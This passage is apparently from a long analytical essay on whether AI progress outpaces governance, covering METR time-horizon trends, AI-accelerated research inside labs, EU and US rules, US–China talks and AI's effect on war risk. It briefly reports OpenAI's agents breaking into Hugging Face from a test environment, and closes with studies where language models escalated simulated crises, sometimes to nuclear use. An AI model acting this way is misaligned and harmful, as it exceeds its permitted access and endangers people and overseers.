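By November Amodei was using the rivalry with China to argue for caution. He wrote that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and could protect its lead by tightening controls on chips. This argument is more careful than the claim that any delay means defeat, but it makes restraint depend on staying ahead, much as Anthropic's February policy does. If Chinese developers caught up, the same reasoning would favor American companies speeding up.

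An owner with a majority of votes could ignore that reasoning and stop without a vote or a treaty. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, this would remove a large part of the competition at once. But the owner could reverse the decision a week later, and competitors would be wise to plan for that unless the owner had made a binding commitment that others could verify.

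## Whether governments can keep up and agree on limits

Unlike an owner, who can stop one company, a government can bind every company in its territory. But according to premise 4, AI now moves too fast for institutions to act in time. Premise 3, applied to states, also implies that a government won't restrain its own companies while a rival government lets its companies proceed.

### From four minutes to a working week

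The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in programming, and find out how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

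From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates were about four months. On 20 November METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

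That figure is third-hand, but it agrees with a calculation from February. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. If Faisal's figure is right, the pace hadn't slowed by November.

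The individual estimates are very noisy. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans are more often guesses than measurements. The trend is less uncertain than the individual estimates. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours took 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and if it was 66 hours, 3.5 months.

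The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On Lee's figures, the climb from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months and was mostly within that easier range, while the climb from 40 minutes to 12 hours took 14 months. Fithian's correction would, if anything, make the recent speed-up look larger.

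A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some exceptions in METR's November tests. Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of governing also lacks answers that a computer can check, and so does choosing what to research next.

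### Progress inside the companies

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, has been rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. At that rate, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months based on Epoch's index and every 3.7 months based on OpenAI's version. These figures match METR's own trend, but they are not an independent check on it because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

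Anthropic may be moving even faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models, and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI is accelerating AI development in the strict sense of raising its growth rate, though this is not yet evidence that it is accelerating a danger.

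There are reasons to doubt the estimate. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not grow faster than before. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

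Outsiders can't settle whether AI development is accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration shows up in models the public has never seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

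Premise 4 leaves out this harm from competition. A regulator needs to know how much time it has, and rivalry gives companies a reason to hide that information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions but acknowledged that policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

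OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its coding agents completed rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates vary with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

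Naam thinks such data discredit the famous charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into task lengths are 41 and 33 times higher. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or some 20 months at four months per doubling. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, that lag would stay the same, which would give institutions a little more time but wouldn't change the argument much. But Naam says the gap is widening. If he is right, the lag will grow every year, which would help his side considerably.

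### Eighty months for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, moved the first of these duties to 2 December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported.

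The first high-risk duties take effect 80 months after the proposal. In that time, the task horizon would double about 11 times if it doubled every seven months, a roughly 2,000-fold increase, or 20 times if it doubled every four months, a roughly millionfold increase. The pace quickened around 2024, so if the faster rate lasts through 2027, the total will be about 16 doublings.

These numbers exaggerate the problem. A rule that employers must test their hiring software for bias does not become obsolete when the software improves. And 80 months is not typical even of this law. Its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Legislators added those duties after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so adding them and bringing them into force took less than three years.

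Rules tied to a technical threshold become outdated much faster. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would halve five times between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and December 2027. A developer could then match the performance of a model at the threshold with a thirty-second of the computing, without triggering the presumption. The Commission can revise the threshold without going back to Parliament, but it must first recognize that the threshold is outdated.

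American states have been somewhat quicker. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers the largest developers and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has an AI audit law, but the audits don't start until 2028. At the recent pace, there would be at least three doublings between the end of 2026 and the start of the audits.

China shows that a government can move faster than any of these. Its interim measures on generative AI came out in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists them among the country's efforts. A state with no opposition parties and no independent courts can skip most of the steps that slowed Europe. But the measures mainly govern what public chatbots may produce, and extending censorship to a new medium is easier than working out how to control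 an autonomous agent.

Democracies can also act quickly if they settle for promises. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". An audit could still find something that forces a company to act. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine.

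### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that something like their compressed century, described earlier as a thought experiment, could happen. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, through more computing, more efficient algorithms and more copies running at once. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at roughly the same rate as AI's.

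If progress depends on research effort alone, making a century of progress in a decade would require ten times today's effort at the start. It would also require fitting ten years of growth in effort into every year, which means 48 per cent annual growth. By the end of the decade, effort would be about 500 times what it is now. If AI research effort started equal to human research effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass that level in two years.

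The argument is weakest where it relies on "research effort alone". A drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, and a new reactor has to be built before anyone can learn from its faults. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments could hold progress back, but think abundant research labour would find ways round many obstacles. They also think governments can't just wait for better AI advisers. Decisions about new weapons, or about who controls the most capable systems, might have to be made before the advisers are good enough, and some would be hard to reverse.

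Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) disputes a later step in the argument. They distinguish inventing new methods, building products and the slow spread of those products through the economy, and argue that a technology affects society only as it spreads. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a month-long task horizon in a laboratory is a measure of invention and does not by itself set a deadline for governments. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* made the same point about business in May, after one of METR's records, arguing that a new record would not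 persuade American companies to hand control to AI.

Adoption figures support them. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of American firms to use AI at all.

The Census figure can't fairly be compared directly with a doubling every four months, because a share of firms can't exceed 100 per cent and a task horizon has no ceiling. The figure also doesn't measure how extensively each firm uses AI. A firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has handed over its accounts, and a bakery counts the same as a bank. Armies and intelligence agencies aren't covered at all. METR's horizon measures what the best model can do in a test, but not whether anyone uses it.

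Both kinds of measure miss the most intensive users. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. AI has spread very fast within the few companies that build it, which are the companies whose speed is in question. The Hugging Face break-in poses a similar problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents did the damage from a test environment, without any hospital or ministry having to adopt them first. Defenders contained the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite that as society adapting. But the harm came at the invention stage, when on their account there should still have been time to adapt.

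Premise 4 therefore looks strong for dangers that need only a few users, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research, but it is much weaker for dangers that depend on millions of firms changing how they work. The latter include most effects on jobs and much of the extra consumption that worries Hagens. Legislators may well have the years they usually take to respond to these.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

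Even a quick and competent government controls only its own companies. The two governments that matter most for frontier AI, those of the United States and China, have begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

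An incident channel is suited to dangers in which both sides lose, although it does not restrain either side or require it to give up any capability. If an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other without orders, both governments would want to be able to say so, and be believed, before anyone retaliated.

Trump and Xi went further when they met again in China on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, told CNBC they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that this appeared in no written statement after the talks. The understanding is therefore broader but weaker than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. They agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written account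 of the meeting.

The words also don't define what counts as involvement, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He said that the Chinese army wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries. Even with a definition, neither side could easily check whether the other was following it, because a command centre where a person makes the decisions looks much like one where a person approves whatever the machine recommends.

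Governments have not agreed on the pace of AI development. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. China's leaders talk more about safety and international rules, but they are not slowing down. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

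They also disagree about where any rules should come from. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's framework, written mainly at Chinese institutes for the World Internet Conference, would put the United Nations at the centre. It criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that has failed to stop AI spreading. Trump rejects a global body, and Washington relies on export controls. Two-way talks on narrow dangers may be all that both governments will accept for now.

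The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari disagrees with Trump and called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Indian Express notes that Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's appeal to slow down, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. For the moment, several of the companies in the AI race are asking for restraint, and the government that could impose it is refusing. This does not fit easily with premise 3, that competition puts pressure on everyone.

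### What slowing down would cost the leader

The United States might be able to regulate AI without waiting for China, although the usual argument for refusing limits is that whoever slows down loses. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If these estimates are right, slowing American development would also slow Chinese development.

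The smaller gap comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's author would add two months to the American lead that the headline figures leave out, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

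The larger gap depends on a calculation by IFP, a think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which, on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Distillation means prompting one model and using its responses to train another (CNAS 2026). Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had found three Chinese firms using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges, in breach of its terms.

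ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" for how Chinese AI developers follow American ones, after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can wait until training data that American companies bought at a premium becomes cheap, copy efficiency gains that others have demonstrated, read about promising techniques, or steal secrets.

One of the two ways of slowing AI development that ChinaTalk considers is for a government to restrict what companies use, for instance by limiting computing or the automation of AI research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing used for the last. By IFP's figures, each doubling of computing accounts for a little over three months of lead, so halving American developers' computing would shorten their lead by about that much.

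Alternatively, companies could keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The real gap might not change much, but China would appear almost level to anyone comparing release dates. A government that chose this policy would have to defend it while it seemed to be losing in the public rankings.

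Some of the objections concern distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but says it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes it as only a shortcut to one kind of training data. Fudan University's commentary complains that American policymakers have turned a neutral technique into a matter of theft and security. ChinaTalk's broader concept of drafting partly answers these objections, since its case does not need distillation to be the main channel. But its number comes largely from distillation, and ChinaTalk admits that there is little evidence behind IFP's estimate.

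Others may also be able to reproduce a capability without a model to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch suggests there may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which learning that something is possible is enough to prompt others to attempt it. If so, holding a model back would help only if the company kept quiet about what the model could do.

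The gap between American and Chinese AI is also hard to define, and it changes over time. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* says the gap that matters is the time one country takes to develop what the other already has. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that being months behind does not necessarily mean being months worse at research, and can reflect a wait for access to data and tools. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that the American lead had seemed to be growing until the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition* cites a joint American and British assessment that put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, close to the average.

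ChinaTalk estimates how far American work has advanced Chinese developers, but what the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much slower those developers would go without that work. The table shows how long the American lead, measured in months of progress at today's speed, would last if the United States halved its pace.

| Chinese pace after the American slowdown | Lead of 7 months lasts | Lead of 9 months lasts |
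|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 months | 18 months |
| Cut by a quarter | 28 months | 36 months |
| Cut by half | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The top row is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese developers could catch up by copying released models but would then have to find the next advance themselves, with far less computing power. However, a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead might spend much more, which the table doesn't account for.

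Cutting off distillation also changes the trade-offs of an American slowdown. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, leaving more time for caution. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow it.

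The size of America's computing lead over China is less disputed. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* predicts that the lead will last through 2027 even if Washington enforces its chip controls badly and China pools nearly all its chips. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, however, warns of a close race unless policymakers tighten the controls. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its worry is consistent with Amodei's argument that a lead is what makes precautions feasible.

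On this evidence, the United States is not caught in a strict version of the trap in premise 3, at least for a slowdown of about a year. It could slow down somewhat and probably stay ahead, but its government has chosen not to. China is already behind, so slowing down alone would only widen the gap, and it has little reason to offer restraint first.

But the American lead is short compared with the time lawmaking takes. A year or two of development at half speed would be long enough to install monitoring, secure the models' weights and place evaluators inside the companies, but not to draft, pass and enforce another AI Act. At Europe's pace, that would take several times as long as the lead would last.

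## Whether AI makes war between major powers more likely

The AI lead that allows Washington to be cautious may alarm Beijing. Under Premise 4, AI speeds up conflict faster than institutions adapt, which would matter most in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The United States and China last fought each other in Korea, from 1950 to 1953, so there is no recent trend in such wars to measure. Smaller conflicts and military budgets still show what was happening before AI could have had much influence.

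### Conflicts and budgets before and after 2022

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counts a conflict when fighting that involves at least one government kills 25 or more people in a year. It recorded about 30 conflicts in 2010, 56 in 2020 and 61 in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Most were civil wars. The number rose about 6 per cent a year in the 2010s and about 5 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The counts are too small to distinguish between those two rates, but the rise began long before large language models came into wide use and had not obviously sped up by 2024.

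World military spending grew in real terms by 3.7 per cent in 2022, 6.8 per cent in 2023 and 9.4 per cent in 2024, when it reached $2.7 trillion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the fastest increases came in countries at war or close to one. In 2024 spending grew by 65 per cent in Israel, 38 per cent in Russia and 28 per cent in Germany. It grew by 5.7 per cent in the United States and 7 per cent in China, both less than the world average. If rivalry over AI were driving the surge, the effect should appear first in the United States and China.

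These figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already accelerated conflict by 2024. They can't rule out a growing danger of a war that has not happened. The argument for that danger has to rest on the ways AI could make such a war more likely.

### A fall in power, in one step or in six

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should prefer to agree on whatever division a war would probably produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, which gives a declining rival a reason to fight now.

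An invented example shows when this leads to war. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. The winner of a war would get all of it permanently, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of power. Fighting would lower each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on. Both states value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. The declining state now holds half the power. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period, which is worth 4.0 in total.

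Suppose the declining state's power will fall to 0.2 before the next period. Fighting will then be worth only 1.0 to it, so the stronger rival will offer no more than that. The most the rival can do today is concede everything, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9, and the declining state attacks. The rival would promise better terms for later, but it would have no reason to honour them once it was strong. Even if it offered the most it would give up to avoid a war, which is 0.3 a period when it has 0.8 of the power, the value of peace would rise only to 3.7, which is still too low to prevent the attack.

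If the same fall comes in six steps of 0.05, the rival can make peace worthwhile every time:

| Declining state's power | Value of fighting now | Smallest concession that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 (from then on) | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A state with power p that is about to lose d in one period needs a concession of p − 0.1 + 9d to stay at peace. The rival can concede at most 1, so at equal power peace breaks down once d exceeds about 0.067. Peace therefore survives a total loss of 0.3 spread evenly over five periods, but not over four. The outcome depends on how fast power shifts rather than how much shifts in total. If AI compressed the same decline from six periods into three, it would turn a peaceful adjustment into a war, even though the final balance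 of power would be the same.

In the example, the prospect of even a brief lead in AI causes war. Some analysts think any lead would be brief because spies would soon copy the breakthrough. But a state that holds 0.8 of the power for a single period, and expects to fall back to 0.5, gets 7.0 from fighting during that period and at most 6.4 from peace. It would therefore attack while it was ahead, so its rival, foreseeing this, attacks first.

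The losses from fighting matter much more. If they exceeded 0.4 a period for each side, the declining state would accept even the sudden fall. Losses in a nuclear war would be far larger, so the example gives little reason to expect a preventive war while both sides can retaliate. The example also assumes that everyone can see the shift coming, and it concerns power, not the ability of the best AI model. An American lead of seven or nine months in models shifts power only once armies and industries use the models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this happens slowly, AI may shift power gradually even if laboratories advance quickly.

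### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

RAND, an American research institute, has studied whether governments would fight over AI itself. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would push a state towards attacking and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most intellectual work. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, RAND found that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe AI will become that powerful.

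IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that for Chinese leaders to consider preventive war, they would have to expect the Communist Party to lose power or China to cease to be a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this makes preventive war less likely but also makes politicians careless about losing control of AI. Explaining the technology to governments could therefore make them more careful about control but also make preventive war more likely. Leaders are also taking the idea more seriously than they did. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would give a Chinese general who took it literally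 grounds for alarm.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that threats of sabotage could keep the peace, because each power would give up a bid for dominance that it expected the others to sabotage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. The objection about intelligence looks even stronger after Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, which left outsiders unsure about the company's progress.

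Rendall and colleagues accept most of this. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, a more familiar flashpoint, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes in an already dangerous dispute.

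In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for such dangers without trying to win the race or slow it. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the example above, this would reduce how much power a breakthrough could shift, which would help no matter which country made the breakthrough.

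### Misjudged strength and hurried decisions

A war can also begin because both sides expect to win. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about who was stronger. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. These worries seem well founded, since even for a single public model, the high end of METR's estimate can be ten or more times the low end. Uncertainty can also make a government hesitate, but it leads to war when each side assumes that it is the stronger one.

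Time pressure could make such mistakes harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which might tempt a government to delegate the launch of nuclear weapons to machines. A state losing ground might be the most tempted, because it would fear that an attack could kill its leaders before they responded. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if that happened. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have since promised in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

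Leaders had little time to respond to a nuclear attack long before AI. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. AI doesn't shorten these flight times. It could give leaders a few more minutes by checking a warning quickly, or take minutes away if commanders had to work out whether an AI system had raised a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer's report of five incoming American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An AI system might reason the same way, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a system short of superintelligence could miss things people grasp intuitively, that adversaries could manipulate it, and that officers might trust it too much.

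AI has more scope to shorten decisions in the days before anyone considers nuclear weapons. Air forces, cyber units and propagandists can all act faster with it, so leaders could face the nuclear question after two days of fighting instead of two weeks. This would be acceleration in the sense that leaders would have less time to respond. Neither the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 nor the broader one Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 addresses this problem, because people could make every decision themselves and still have too little time for each.

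### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could remove this ability by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of papers Perry World House commissioned with RAND. Rendall and colleagues summarise him as arguing that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

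A simple calculation supports Fearon. Suppose a state has 200 scattered launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, and on average two would survive. For a 90 per cent chance of leaving none, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of success against each launcher, in an operation it could never rehearse at full scale. The defender could also add decoys or launchers.

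This calculation assumes that an attacker must disable each launcher separately. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many at once, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could threaten command and control. Older and simpler communication links would offer some protection, as would orders that let submarine crews act if they lost contact with home. But those orders are also dangerous, because a crew might lose contact for a reason other than an attack.

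A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that winning the race to AGI is worth less than politicians assume, whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the country that builds AGI first will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AGI undermines deterrence, international security is in grave danger regardless of who wins. This weakens premise 2 as a justification for racing, although rivals may still race for the wealth and influence AGI could bring.

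Unfounded fear could do some of the same damage. A government that wrongly believed its missiles were about to become useless might put them on higher alert, which would leave it less time to discover a mistake. Fearon's argument is reassuring only if military planners accept it, and they tend to prepare for the worst case.

### Getting through the dangerous years faster

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, thinks faster AI development could make the world more stable. In her view, the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are prone to miscalculate because nobody knows what the technology can do or who is ahead. A shorter period would leave fewer chances for error. Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same volume, warning that rapid development encourages developers to cut corners and risks catastrophic accidents,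 misuse or violent conflict.

Kreps's reasoning resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for passing quickly through dangerous levels of technology. If each ambiguous year carried a 1 per cent chance of war, the total chance would be about 9.5 per cent over ten years and about 3 per cent over three. Shortening the period from ten years to three would then be worthwhile unless it added more than 6.5 percentage points of risk in some other way.

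The commitment problem is one such way. Getting through the ambiguous years faster brings clarity sooner, but it also makes the shift in power more abrupt. Which effect is larger depends on what causes wars. Kreps has a good case if states mostly go to war out of ignorance, but if they mostly fight because they can see their position collapsing, clarity makes war more likely, as in the example, where the declining state attacks because it foresees its decline. Her argument also assumes that the arrival of AGI would settle who is stronger. If capabilities kept changing quickly afterwards, the ambiguity would continue.

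Rendall and colleagues list other ways advanced AI could favour peace. It might monitor arms-control agreements, help leaders avoid misperceptions, and produce enough growth to ease conflicts over scarce goods. It might also help states make binding promises, which would remove the commitment problem. But nobody has shown how a government could bind itself like this, and the shift in power might come before the tools for managing it.

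They also question whether the race exists in the form Americans describe. They argue that China has not obviously been trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that Washington's repeated loosening of its chip export limits doesn't look like consistent racing either. They fear that talk of a race could provoke China into one. China's ambitious targets for the use of AI are compatible with this view, since a country can want AI in every factory without aiming for superintelligence. But intentions are hard to read from public behaviour, and a government that did want superintelligence would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

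### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also tested how AI systems act in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

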